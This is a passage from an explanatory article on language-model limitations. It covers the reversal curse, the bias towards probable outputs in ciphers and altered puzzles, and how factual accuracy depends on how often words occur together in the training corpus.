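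These measurements are only modest evidence. The two states are taken just before the model produces different names, so they would differ somewhat even if both drew on a single stored fact. The classifier also can't rule out a nonlinear connection.

Editing experiments support the same conclusion more directly. In *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, Guo, Mao and Guo (2026) found that the state two masked diffusion models, Dream and LLaDA (the 8-billion-parameter model from Nie and colleagues), use to look up a fact depends on which entity is visible. Editing methods carried over from next-token models can change the forward answer without changing the reverse answer. Writing a separate value into the weights for each direction raised accuracy on reverse questions from 22.4% to 63.2% in LLaDA and from 20.3% to 83.6% in Dream.

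### Why masked training carries over to a new word order

Masking "Power is Knowledge" can produce "____ is Knowledge", which trains the model to predict "Power" from "Knowledge". The reverse question, "Knowledge is ____", has the same clue and answer, but the blank is on the other side, and training never scored the model on that arrangement. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues that the training objective can't fully explain why these models do better on reversed questions.

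They analysed a transformer with one layer. When B is visible at position j, its contribution to the score of A at a blank in position i is

$$\alpha_{i,j}\, Y_{A,B}$$

Here Y<sub>A,B</sub> measures how strongly B counts as evidence for A, regardless of their positions. The attention weight α<sub>i,j</sub> determines how much the blank draws on the word at position j. Training on "____ is Knowledge" increases Y for the missing word and "Knowledge", and the model uses the same Y to fill in "Knowledge is ____". The learned association therefore helps in the reversed sentence as long as the blank still attends to "Knowledge". Jeon and colleagues prove that the attention scores in the two arrangements are positively correlated on average, under simplifying assumptions about how the model's internal vectors vary.

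This account depends on how the network represents position. In many current models, relative position affects only the attention weights. BERT instead adds a position vector to each token, so what B contributes depends on where it stands. Jeon and colleagues trained one-layer masked models on pairs of letters in one order only, varying just the position method. In sequences of ten tokens, every version scored at least 98% in the trained order. In the reverse order, the models scored:

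- 11.5% with BERT-style position vectors;
- 43.1% with RoPE, a common method that rotates the vectors used to compute attention;
- 99.8% with ALiBi, which adds a term for distance to the attention score.

A one-layer next-token model scored 0%. Among models trained with the same masked objective on the same data, reverse accuracy varied across almost the whole range from 0% to 100%, depending on the architecture.

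The shared storage that Jeon and colleagues describe is compatible with the two separate entries that Coda-Forno and colleagues propose. The two word orders share Y<sub>A,B</sub>, the evidence for A given B, while predicting B from A uses a different number, Y<sub>B,A</sub>. Masked training strengthens Y<sub>A,B</sub> when it hides A and Y<sub>B,A</sub> when it hides B. Training that never hides A should not strengthen Y<sub>A,B</sub>, which would explain the drop to 0%.

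The theory covers only one-layer models, and it doesn't explain how a model learns that "parent" is the inverse of "child". But larger models show some of the effects it predicts. When Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned LLaDA on family relations in one order, the probability of the right answer to reverse questions rose steadily, but it stayed below the probability for forward questions.

However, masking doesn't guarantee this transfer. Seo and Lim also trained small models on child-to-parent facts without any parent-to-child answers. These models got less than 3% of the parent-to-child questions right, even with masked training in any order.

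### Reversal with next-token training

Kitouni and colleagues call the problem an inherent failure of next-token prediction. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, challenge this claim by changing only the training data. They add statements that map a person to themselves, such as "The name of Alice is Alice", which they call an identity bridge. These statements contain no information about who is married to whom, but they can change which solution the model learns.

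A simplified case with one couple shows how. Let the columns of a matrix stand for the inputs A and B, and the rows for the outputs A and B:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & x \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The forward fact requires the bottom-left entry, from A to B, to be 1, and the identity statements require the same of the two diagonal entries. No training example sets x, the top-right entry, which links B to A. Ma and colleagues use an earlier result that gradient descent in their one-layer transformer tends towards weights with a small nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. For this matrix, the norm is 2.24 at x = 0 and falls to its minimum of 2 at x = 1, so training tends to fill in the reverse link. Without the identity statements, only the bottom-left entry has to be 1, and the norm is smallest when x stays at 0.

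Ma and colleagues then fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on 100 randomly matched couples. Training on the forward facts alone left reverse accuracy at about zero, and adding plain statements like "The name of Alice is Alice" didn't help. The recipe that worked had three kinds of question and answer, with the first repeated six times:

- "The name of Alice's husband is?" Bob.
- "The wife of Alice's husband is?" Alice.
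- "The name of Bob is?" Bob.

After this training, the model answered about 50% of questions like "The wife of Bob is?" correctly. It scored similarly on questions about parents and children.

This recipe supplies much of the missing training signal indirectly. The second question describes Bob without naming him and makes Alice the correct answer after the word "wife". The other two questions have the same answer, which encourages the model to treat "Alice's husband" and "Bob" alike. Replacing "Alice's husband" with "Bob" in the second question gives the reverse fact. The model still has to make that connection itself, since no example gives Bob's name and requires Alice as the answer. But the result is compatible with the finding that a model has to be trained to predict the source. Because the plain statements failed, we also know that training the model to predict Alice isn't enough in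 every context.

The second question, "The wife of Bob is?", also has an easier but wrong solution, which is to copy the name after "wife of". The model learned this shortcut within a few training steps and answered "Bob" almost every time. That error fell to about 10% within the first 200 steps, then slowly became more common again. Accuracy also depended heavily on the names. It was nearly 100% when each name was a single-token number, but 10% when names had three tokens.

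Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, also found that names matter. They trained standard next-token transformers on artificial facts in which each person and each relation was a single symbol. The training data included many facts in both orders, but each test fact in only one. On the reversed test facts, the models reached a mean reciprocal rank of 0.81 to 0.98, where 1 means the right answer always came first. Wang and Sun suggest that with ordinary names, a model forms one representation of a person when reading the name and another when producing it, and doesn't connect the two.

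Next-token prediction is therefore one cause among several. Changing the objective can help. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports a gain of about 70 percentage points on one reversal task after fine-tuning Llama with a bidirectional method. But a model trained on next-token prediction can still learn to reverse facts if the data and the representation of names favour it.

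Much newer models still have trouble retrieving facts they have stored. Google Research's *Empty shelves or lost keys?* tested 13 models with direct and reversed questions, among other kinds. GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 26% to 34% of them when they answered immediately, and 11% to 12% when they reasoned first. These figures cover recall in general, not just reversed questions. For reversed questions, reasoning could help if the model lists possible answers and checks each one in the direction it has learned, much as Seo and Lim did with a procedure outside the model.

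## When do models give the likely answer instead of the correct one?

In most of the reversal experiments, models had no usable way to get from the question to the answer. In other cases, a model may have partly learned a task, so that it can rule out some answers but can't determine which one is correct. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* that such a model will lean towards the answer that is more likely as ordinary text, even if the task has only one correct answer.

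Their main example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 13 (rot-13 for short), "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". To decode a message, a model only has to shift each letter back, so it shouldn't matter what the message says. But a language model looks for the most probable output given the input, and by Bayes' rule

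$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \;\propto\; P(\text{input} \mid \text{output}) \, P(\text{output})$$

The first factor on the right measures how well an output fits the coded message. The second, the output probability, measures how likely the string is as ordinary text, whether or not it is correct. For a perfect decoder, the first factor is zero for every output except the correct one, so the second makes no difference. A neural network's estimates are rarely that exact, so if several outputs still seem possible, their output probabilities help decide between them.

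In one test, the correct decoding was "Because of this, their names were chanted for security reasons", but GPT-4 wrote "changed" instead of "chanted". The coded words also differ by a single letter ("punagrq" and "punatrq"). Suppose that the decoding evidence favours "chanted" by 9 to 1, while ordinary text favours "changed" by 20 to 1. (Both numbers are invented.) Then

$$\frac{P(\text{chanted} \mid \text{code})}{P(\text{changed} \mid \text{code})} = \frac{9}{1} \times \frac{1}{20} = \frac{9}{20}$$

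and the correct word gets a probability of 9/29, or 31%. The table shows the probability of the correct word for other strengths of evidence, and for the case where the message really does say "changed":

| Decoding evidence for the correct word | Correct word is "chanted" | Correct word is "changed" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 (none) | 5% | 95% |
| 9 to 1 | 31% | 99.4% |
| 99 to 1 | 83% | 99.95% |
| 999 to 1 | 98% | 99.995% |

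The same decoding skill can therefore look excellent on one message and poor on another. McCoy and colleagues used a setting that makes models nearly always pick the most probable token, so a model that gave "chanted" a 31% probability would get this word wrong almost every time.

Using output probability in this way helps a model that can't fully decode a message make better predictions, because most coded messages in a corpus are probably ordinary sentences. A model that decoded them exactly would have an even lower loss, so the training objective favours the correct procedure here, but training hasn't taught the model to carry it out reliably.

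### Likely and unlikely answers

McCoy and colleagues gave 11 tasks to five chat models: OpenAI's GPT-4 and the smaller GPT-3.5, Google's Gemini 1.0, Meta's Llama 3 and Anthropic's Claude 3. Most of the tasks, such as reversing or sorting a list of words, have a simple procedure that works equally well on any input.

To vary the output probability, they took sentences from a news site, replaced some words with unlikely ones, and then shuffled the words of the result. This gave three versions of each sentence:

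- likely: "Are they now building a bridge of their own?"
- less likely: "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?"
- unlikely: "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

The models had to recover these sentences from a scrambled or coded form. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy on three of the tasks, with 100 examples of each kind:

| Task | Likely output | Unlikely output |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
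| Reversing a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Swapping each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |

Across five tasks and five models, output probability had a statistically significant effect in 23 of the 25 combinations. The exceptions were Claude 3 on forming acronyms and Gemini 1.0 on ciphers, where it got nothing right.

In the "chanted" test, McCoy and colleagues changed one word in a likely sentence to an unlikely but grammatical one, then encoded the result. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced the likelier sentence more often than the correct one. This test is more specific than a comparison of accuracy, because Bayes' rule also predicts which wrong answer a model will give. Lower accuracy alone could mean that odd sentences are harder for some other reason.

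Counting gave similar results. When the models counted the words in a list, their accuracy often jumped at multiples of ten, which are especially common in text. For every model except Llama 3, accuracy correlated more strongly with how often a number appears in text than with its size. For GPT-4, the correlations were 0.84 and 0.70 respectively (ignoring the sign).

### Rare inputs and rare tasks

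An unlikely input, or a task that rarely appears in the corpus, can also cause errors because either can make the model less accurate at estimating how well an output fits the input.

McCoy and colleagues expected input probability to matter less than output probability, because neural networks often handle new inputs well if they resemble familiar ones. The cipher lets us compare the two, since a sentence is the model's output in decoding and its input in encoding. When GPT-4 encoded sentences in rot-13, its accuracy was 21% for likely sentences and 11% for unlikely ones, a much smaller gap than in decoding. Input probability had no significant effect on GPT-3.5's accuracy.

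The only task on which input probability had a large effect in all five models was giving a public figure's birthday, which cannot be worked out from a rule. McCoy and colleagues cite earlier studies that found similar effects in factual recall and arithmetic.

Task frequency had a stronger effect. In a large web corpus, the most common shifts are 1, 3 (which Julius Caesar used) and 13 (which internet forums use to hide spoilers). GPT-4 decoded at least 50% of messages with these shifts and less than 3% with any other. It succeeded with shifts of 1 and 3 but failed with 2, so the size of the shift doesn't explain the difference. Claude 3 did well on some rare shifts, which suggests that it had learned a more general method, but it too did especially well at 13.

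The same pattern appeared in other pairs of tasks:

- Forming an acronym from the first letters of words was much easier for all five models than forming one from the second letters.
- All five models sorted words better into alphabetical order than into reverse order, which is about 150 times rarer in text.
- GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 did reasonably well at calculating (9/5)x + 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but poorly at calculating (7/5)x + 31.
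- GPT-4's accuracy at translating English into Pig Latin, a word game that adds "-ay" to the ends of words, was 42% for the most common version of the game and 23% for a rare one.

When GPT-4 couldn't decode a message at all, it often produced a well-known saying or quotation. In one case, the correct answer was a sentence about a university professor, but GPT-4 gave the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. This fits the first row of the table on "chanted" and "changed", where the input gives no usable evidence, so the answer depends only on output probability.

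In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026), researchers give small Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models random letters and ask which shift produced them. Random letters fit all shifts equally well, so a consistent preference for one shift has to come from the model.

### How much is due to next-token prediction

McCoy and colleagues claim that some tasks and examples are harder for language models than others, not that the harder ones are impossible. They therefore used simple prompts. When they asked GPT-4 to work through ciphers step by step, its accuracy rose substantially, but it still did better on common shifts and likely sentences. They expect a model that can write and run a program to do well on such tasks.

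They also say that objectives other than next-token prediction may have these effects. Any system that models the distribution of text would probably be sensitive to output probability, and any system that learns from statistics would probably be sensitive to task frequency. By this reasoning, masked language models and masked diffusion models should show the same effects, but the study didn't include any.

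The corpus determines which tasks are common. If every shift appeared equally often, rot-13 would lose the advantage of being more common, though likely sentences might still be easier to decode than unlikely ones. Post-training may also contribute, because all five models had been through it and McCoy and colleagues didn't examine its effects separately.

The study also doesn't show that these effects are unique to language models. People, too, read likely sentences more easily and do better on tasks they have practised. McCoy and colleagues didn't test people on the same tasks, but they suspect that people are less sensitive to probability, because a person can apply an explicit procedure to any shift cipher.

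### Models that reason before answering

A model that writes out each step should have better evidence about the answer, and so depend less on output probability. Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 25 texts made of real words and 25 made of nonsense words. When decoding, GPT-4o listed the letter substitutions before answering. These are the shares of texts it decoded without any mistakes:

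| Shift | Real words | Nonsense words |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 28% |
| 6 | 80% | 40% |
| 9 | 68% | 32% |

Musawi and Lu suggest that the model had memorised the coded forms of some real words. Another explanation, based on the Bayesian account, is that a model that gets one letter of "bridge" wrong can still recover the word from the other letters, but can't correct a nonsense word this way. That would also explain why the nonsense words were no easier at the common shift of 3. In some cases, GPT-4o listed every substitution correctly and still gave the wrong final answer.

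o1 was a stronger test because OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train it to reason before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) ran an early version, o1-preview, on some of their original tasks. On rot-13, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. It also did better on likely outputs in the other three tasks used to test this, although it was often much more accurate overall than earlier models.

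Task frequency mattered far less than before. On the original test sets, o1-preview did about equally well on common and rare versions of all five tasks. But its accuracy was often close to 100%, which could hide a difference, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1-preview was better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order. It also decoded rot-13 better than rot-12, but only when the sentences were unlikely.

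OpenAI hid the model's reasoning but reported how many tokens the model used. It tended to use more tokens when the correct output was unlikely. It also used far more to form acronyms from second letters, the rarer version of the task, than from first letters, a difference in difficulty that was barely visible in its accuracy (99.9% and 100%).

McCoy and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why the effects remain. The model still generates its reasoning token by token, so likely text may have an advantage at every step. The model may also favour reasoning that leads to a likely answer, because that answer seems more plausible.

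The latest model that McCoy and colleagues tested was o1-preview, from September 2024, so the figures of 47% and 92% don't describe current models. *Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) tested models on seven-letter words coded with each of the 25 shifts. With simple step-by-step prompts, GPT-4o decoded 79.5% of the words, and o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, decoded 93.6% to 98.4%, depending on how much it reasoned. Rare shifts were therefore not a serious obstacle for o3-mini. But the test used only high-probability words, so the results don't show whether unlikely outputs were still harder.

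*The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tests models with questions about plausible and implausible sentences. On the easier questions about complex sentences, reasoning raised Claude's accuracy by 48.9 points for implausible sentences and by 13.7 points for plausible ones. This suggests that reasoning made Claude rely less on what usually happens in the world. Gemini and DeepSeek gained more on plausible sentences than on implausible ones, so reasoning doesn't reduce this bias in every model.

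### Memorised phrases

The conflict is sharper when the prompt tells a model not to give the likely answer. In 2022 and 2023, a public contest called the Inverse Scaling Prize collected tasks on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, describe the 11 winning tasks, three of which set an instruction in the prompt against text or a meaning that the model already knew:

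- **Memo Trap** asks for a quote that ends in the word "heavy" and begins "Absence makes the heart grow". The model has to choose between "heavy" and "fonder".
- **Resisting Correction** asks the model to repeat a sentence exactly, including a misspelling such as "prios" for "priors".
- **Redefine** defines π as 462 and asks for its first digit.

People found these tasks easy, and their answers matched the intended ones in every case checked. On Memo Trap, most model families got steadily worse as training compute increased. GPT-4 scored below the 50% expected from guessing, and below every GPT-3 model.

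McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models rely more on what they learned in pretraining and less on the prompt. A model that predicts its training text better will usually give "fonder" a higher probability after "Absence makes the heart grow". If the prompt asks for a different ending, the model will follow that instruction less often unless the instruction's effect grows just as fast. This would explain how a model can get better at the training objective and worse at the intended task.

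However, a model that chooses "fonder" might still end the quote with "heavy" a few words later. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge this flaw and suggest adding a full stop to each option.

Post-training didn't always help. On Resisting Correction, performance fell more steeply with size in some models that developers had trained further to follow instructions or satisfy users. McKenzie and colleagues found this surprising, but people may have rewarded these models for well-written replies, which could make them more likely to correct a misspelling.

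In another of the winning tasks, the likely answer comes from the prompt itself. The model has to continue "A, B, A, B, A" with an unexpected symbol, so the correct answer is "A" and not the likely "B". Almost all the larger models scored zero. Some of the smallest did better, perhaps because they were worse at detecting the pattern.

Performance doesn't always keep declining as models get larger. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that performance on six of the 11 tasks got worse at first and then improved in sufficiently large models. Adding one worked example to the prompt stopped the steady decline on all the tasks.

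By 2025, reasoning models did well on most of these tasks. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini on nine of them with different amounts of reasoning. On Resisting Correction, all three models improved when they reasoned for longer. On Memo Trap, o3 and o4-mini also improved, but Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with reasoning on than off. On Redefine, more reasoning helped Claude Sonnet 4 and made little difference to the other two.

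### Familiar tasks with changed rules

A model can also handle a common version of a task without having learned a method that works for other versions. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested this with counterfactual tasks, which keep the reasoning the same but change one usual assumption. For example, 27 + 62 is 89 in base 10 but 100 in base 9, where a carry happens at nine instead of ten.

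Across 11 tasks, they compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 on the usual and changed versions. These are some of GPT-4's results when the prompt told it to think step by step:

| Task | Change | Usual version | Changed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 instead of base 10 | 98.2% | 38.6% |
| Working out what a Python program outputs | List positions start at 1 instead of 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% |
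| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops start in each other's places | 87.8% | 53.6% |
| Drawing a logical conclusion | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% |

On the chess task with the changed starting position, GPT-4 scored barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Without the step-by-step instruction, it scored 100% on addition in base 10 and 23.4% in base 9.

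A model might fail because it doesn't understand the change. To check, Wu and colleagues asked simpler questions about the new rules, such as which number comes next in base 9. GPT-4 got 90% of those right, and it always gave the correct starting squares for the swapped chess pieces. So it could state the new rules much more reliably than it could apply them.

GPT-4's accuracy seemed to depend more on how common a version of a task is in ordinary text than on how similar it is to the usual version. On arithmetic without step-by-step reasoning, it scored 82.3% in base 8 and 63.0% in base 16, both of which programmers often use, but 23.4% in base 9 and 38.4% in base 11, the two closest to base 10. McCoy and colleagues regard these results as a special case of the effect of task frequency, though Wu and colleagues, who ran the tests, didn't count how often each version appears in a corpus.

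Some of the errors also suggest that the models fell back on what is normally true. When Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to draw objects upside down or rotated, it sometimes drew them the normal way up, even though it had correctly turned a test line in the same picture. In the logic task, models did better when the correct answer agreed with what they considered true in the real world, which suggests they sometimes judged the conclusion by itself and ignored the premises.

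The changed tasks may be harder for reasons unrelated to training. For example, sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average, and a musician might move a melody to a new key by first recalling it in the familiar one. But these reasons would not easily explain the differences between number bases.

The models had also learned something more general than the common version of each task. They usually scored above chance on the changed tasks, and those that did better on the common version tended to do better on the changed one. With 16 worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 rose to 88.4%, compared with 99.9% in base 10. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and memorisation can both contribute to the same answer.

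### Familiar puzzles with changed answers

Later studies applied this idea to famous puzzles, changing a few words so that the well-known answer was wrong. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested 11 models on 25 classic logic puzzles and 149 altered versions. The models solved nearly all the originals but did significantly worse than people on the altered ones, often confidently giving the memorised solution.

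*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) tested models on difficult puzzles that had been changed to make the answer trivial. The wrong answers from the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek R1 were usually the answers to the original puzzles. All the models tested did better when the same easy problem was described in a different setting. Since the reasoning hadn't changed, this suggests that the familiar wording caused the errors.

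Reasoning can even lead a model to solve the familiar version of a puzzle instead of the one it was given. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) gives an example based on the Fibonacci rabbit problem, in which a pair of rabbits keeps multiplying. In the altered version, the pair is permanently infertile. A model without reasoning correctly concluded that the population would stay the same. A reasoning model rejected this answer as too trivial, treated the infertility as temporary, and calculated the usual growth. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) describes a similar tendency in fine-tuned models, which often ignored an altered rule and used the one they had memorised.

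Gema and colleagues worded a trivial counting question like a famous paradox. With reasoning, o3 did better when they added more irrelevant puzzle text. They suggest that the extra text made the paradox harder to recognise, so the model focused more on the actual question.

The most recent of these studies includes a comparison with people. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, collected 30 riddles and removed the trick from each. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered each question ten times, and 100 people answered six questions each:

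| | Real riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

In 90.8% of their errors on the altered riddles, the models treated a straightforward question as a trick question. To check for memorisation, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue. The better a model could reproduce a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. If the altered riddles were simply confusing, memorising the originals shouldn't have made them harder.

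All nine models answered without an extended reasoning mode, so the results don't show how they would do with one. Fascendini and colleagues also consider the objection that looking for a trick is sensible because nearly every text that sounds like a riddle has one. This is the same kind of inference as choosing "changed" over "chanted" when the evidence is weak, but here the prompt plainly says that the cowboy left on Monday.

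Gemini 3.1 Pro answered most of the altered riddles literally, while each of the other eight models answered more than a third of them as if there were a trick. If all nine were first trained on next-token prediction, as most large language models are, the difference must come from something other than that objective, such as their training data, size or post-training.

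## How far do answers depend on how often words occur together in the corpus?

In the riddle experiment, researchers judged how familiar a riddle was by asking each model to recite it. When a model's training corpus is public, they can measure familiarity more directly by counting how often the words in a question occur, alone or together, and comparing the counts with the model's accuracy. Most of the studies that first did this date from 2022 and 2023, so the models they tested and the accuracy figures they reported are now far out of date. But they ran into a problem that remains. A model may answer questions about frequent facts better because it has learned those facts better, or because it picks words that often go together.

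### Sums with common and rare numbers

In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-J, an open next-token model with 6 billion parameters trained on the Pile, a public corpus of 800 gigabytes. They asked it questions like "What is 24 times 18?", with the first number below 100 and the second at most 50. If a model has learned to multiply, how often 24 appears in its training text shouldn't affect its accuracy.

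GPT-J's accuracy at arithmetic depended heavily on how often the numbers occurred in the corpus. With two worked examples in the prompt, it got 36% of the multiplications right, but it did 78 percentage points better when the first number was among the most common tenth than when it was among the rarest tenth. On addition, where it got 88% right, the gap was 17 points. Even the "rare" numbers occurred millions of times in the corpus.

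Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim. Common numbers are often small or round, and 10 × 18 is easier than 97 × 18 for anyone. Size can't fully explain the accuracy gap between common and rare numbers, though, since GPT-J's accuracy differed by more than 20 points between 23 and 24. The gap also disappeared when the task was converting decades into years, which only requires adding a zero. After eight examples, GPT-J got 99.6% of these conversions right, whether the number was common or rare.

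*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) examined when accuracy begins to follow frequency during training. For each snapshot of a model, the study counted only the text the model had already seen. In models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, the effect appeared after about 65,000 steps, 45% of the way through training. On multiplication, the accuracy gap between common and rare numbers then kept widening. Smaller models hardly showed the effect.

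This timing is very different from that of the reliance on single-word frequencies, which appears early and fades as training goes on. But the small models and early snapshots could barely do the tasks, and a model that gets every sum wrong can't do better on common numbers than on rare ones. So the widening gap may only mean that the larger models learned the sums with common numbers first.

### Rare facts

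For facts, the natural measure is how often the two names in a fact occur together. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, took quiz questions such as "In what city was the poet Dante born?" and counted the documents that mention both names, in this case Dante and Florence. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when about 10 documents mentioned both names and more than 55% when about 10,000 did.

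The frequency of the individual names didn't fully explain this, since accuracy no longer depended on it among questions whose two names appeared together in fewer than five documents. The models did worse on questions about rare facts because they hadn't stored those facts, not because the questions were harder to understand. People who had the background text in front of them did best on those questions, and so did models given the right Wikipedia paragraph in the prompt.

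Kandpal and colleagues also ran an experiment that few others could afford. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time after deleting every relevant document for a sample of questions, about 30% of the corpus. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. This is good evidence that the documents caused the correct answers. However, deleting the documents that mention Dante and Florence removes the statements of the fact as well as the word pair, so any learner would do worse. (When Kandpal and colleagues read a sample of the documents they had counted as relevant, a third contained enough information to answer the question.)

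By extending the trend in the BLOOM models, they also estimated that a model would need more than 10<sup>18</sup> parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. That is millions of times more than the largest BLOOM model had. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2023) reached a more pessimistic conclusion, that larger models mainly recalled more of the popular facts and improved little on rare ones.

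Those forecasts look doubtful now. GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro had stored nearly all the facts in the Google Research test of storage and recall, although that test used different questions, so the comparison is loose. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, describe persistent failures on rare, specialised and cultural knowledge, despite better average performance.

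### More evidence or word association?

None of these results shows that the models used a shortcut. Facts that appear more often in the corpus also come with more evidence, in more wordings and from more sources. If a model learned facts properly but needed several training examples to retain each one, its accuracy would also rise with frequency, as BLOOM's did.

To tell the two explanations apart, researchers need cases where each predicts a different answer, such as when the word that occurs most often with a name is the wrong answer. "Canada" may occur with "Toronto" more often than with "Ottawa", but a model that has learned what a capital is should still answer Ottawa when asked for Canada's.

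Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, used document counts from the Pile to look for errors in which GPT-J chose a word that occurred with the subject more often than the right answer did. For example, when asked who owns Bell Labs, GPT-J chose Google, which appears with Bell Labs in 5,167 documents, over the correct answer, Nokia, which appears with it in 1,744. Such cases made up 38% of GPT-J's errors. That share rose from 0% when the right answer appeared in every document about the subject to 95% when it appeared in almost none.

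That rise from 0% to 95% is less impressive than it looks. If the right answer is in every document about the subject, no wrong answer can be more frequent, and if it is in almost none, nearly any plausible wrong answer will be more frequent. The figures for the rarest facts are more informative. The right answer appeared in about 1% of the documents that mentioned the subject, while GPT-J's wrong answer appeared in 26% on average. GPT-J was therefore choosing words that often occur with the subject rather than just any word of the right type.

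Kang and Choi also built a baseline that uses only co-occurrence counts. For each question, it picks the candidate that appears with the subject in the most documents. When the candidates included only words of the right type, such as cities for a question about capitals, the baseline got about 60% of the facts right, as many as GPT-J. So most of the facts in this benchmark can't distinguish a model that has learned them from one that follows word association, because both give the same answer.

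Another way to separate the explanations is to keep the names and change the relation between them. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) did this with 32 masked language models, including BERT, in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*. For example, they replaced "X worked for Y" with "X acquired Y", which calls for the same kind of answer but probably a different one. A model that relies on word association will fill in Y in both sentences with the name that occurs most often with X.

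They couldn't retrain every model with different counts, so they estimated what would have happened from the existing data. The method requires a diagram of what influences what, which shows which other variables Z to adjust for:

$$P(Y \mid \text{do}(X)) = \sum_z P(Y \mid X, Z=z)\,P(Z=z)$$

Here X is whether a word is the one that occurs most often with the subject, Y is whether the model gives that word, and Z is roughly how often the word and the subject occur together. The "do" means that the researcher sets X instead of observing it. The effect is the difference between the results for the two values of X.

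For the smaller BERT model, being the word that occurred most often with the subject raised the chance that the model gave that word by 18.5 percentage points. Being the word that occurred most often with the phrase, whatever the subject, raised it by 12.4 points, and the model having seen the exact sentence in training raised it by only 3.0 points. Since BERT is a masked model, a preference for words that often occur together doesn't depend on predicting text from left to right.

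The estimate assumes that the diagram includes everything that affects both the counts and the answers, an assumption Elazar and colleagues call strong and untestable. The sample also included the original sentences, where the most frequently co-occurring word is often correct, so part of the 18.5 points may reflect knowledge rather than association.

### The same facts in different text

A cleaner design keeps the facts fixed and changes how the training text presents them. In *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) invented countries, their capitals and the animals those capitals are famous for, so that no model could have already learned the answers. They fine-tuned Llama 3 and Gemma models on one of two kinds of text.

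The first kind of text states each fact directly in ten different wordings, such as "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton." The second kind never states the fact directly. Zhang and colleagues illustrate it with a passage about real cities: London is coloured red, Paris green and Rome blue, and the capital of France is coloured green. The colours mean nothing outside the passage. To predict the last word, a model has to connect France with Paris and Paris with green, although London and Rome also appear alongside France.

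These are the results for the Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters:

| Question | Direct statements | Indirect passages |
|---|---|---|
| Which animal is Copperton famous for? | 100% | 100% |
| The same question as multiple choice | 58.2% | 98.8% |
| Which city is famous for its lion? | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| Which of two cities' animals runs faster? | 65.0% | 84.0% |
| Which animal is Andoria's capital famous for? | 38.8% | 92.5% |

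The simple question doesn't distinguish the two models. The model trained on direct statements has learned that "lion" is likely to follow "Copperton is famous for". But the last question doesn't mention Copperton, so the model has to work out the city first and then use it to find the animal. A learned word pair is little help unless one of the words is in the prompt. The larger Llama 3, with 70 billion parameters, didn't do better, scoring 35.0% on the last question after direct statements and 91.2% after indirect passages.

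A negation test gave a similar result. After the direct statements, models gave the right city about the same probability whether the prompt was "The capital city of Andoria is" or "The capital city of Andoria is not", but after the indirect passages, they gave it a much higher probability when the prompt did not contain "not".

To find where the models had stored the facts, Zhang and colleagues reset groups of layers to their values from before fine-tuning. After training on direct statements, answers to the simple question depended mostly on the middle layers, while multiple-choice answers depended on the lowest third. After training on indirect passages, both depended on the lowest third. The useful form of a fact and the mere word pair therefore seem to be stored in partly different layers.

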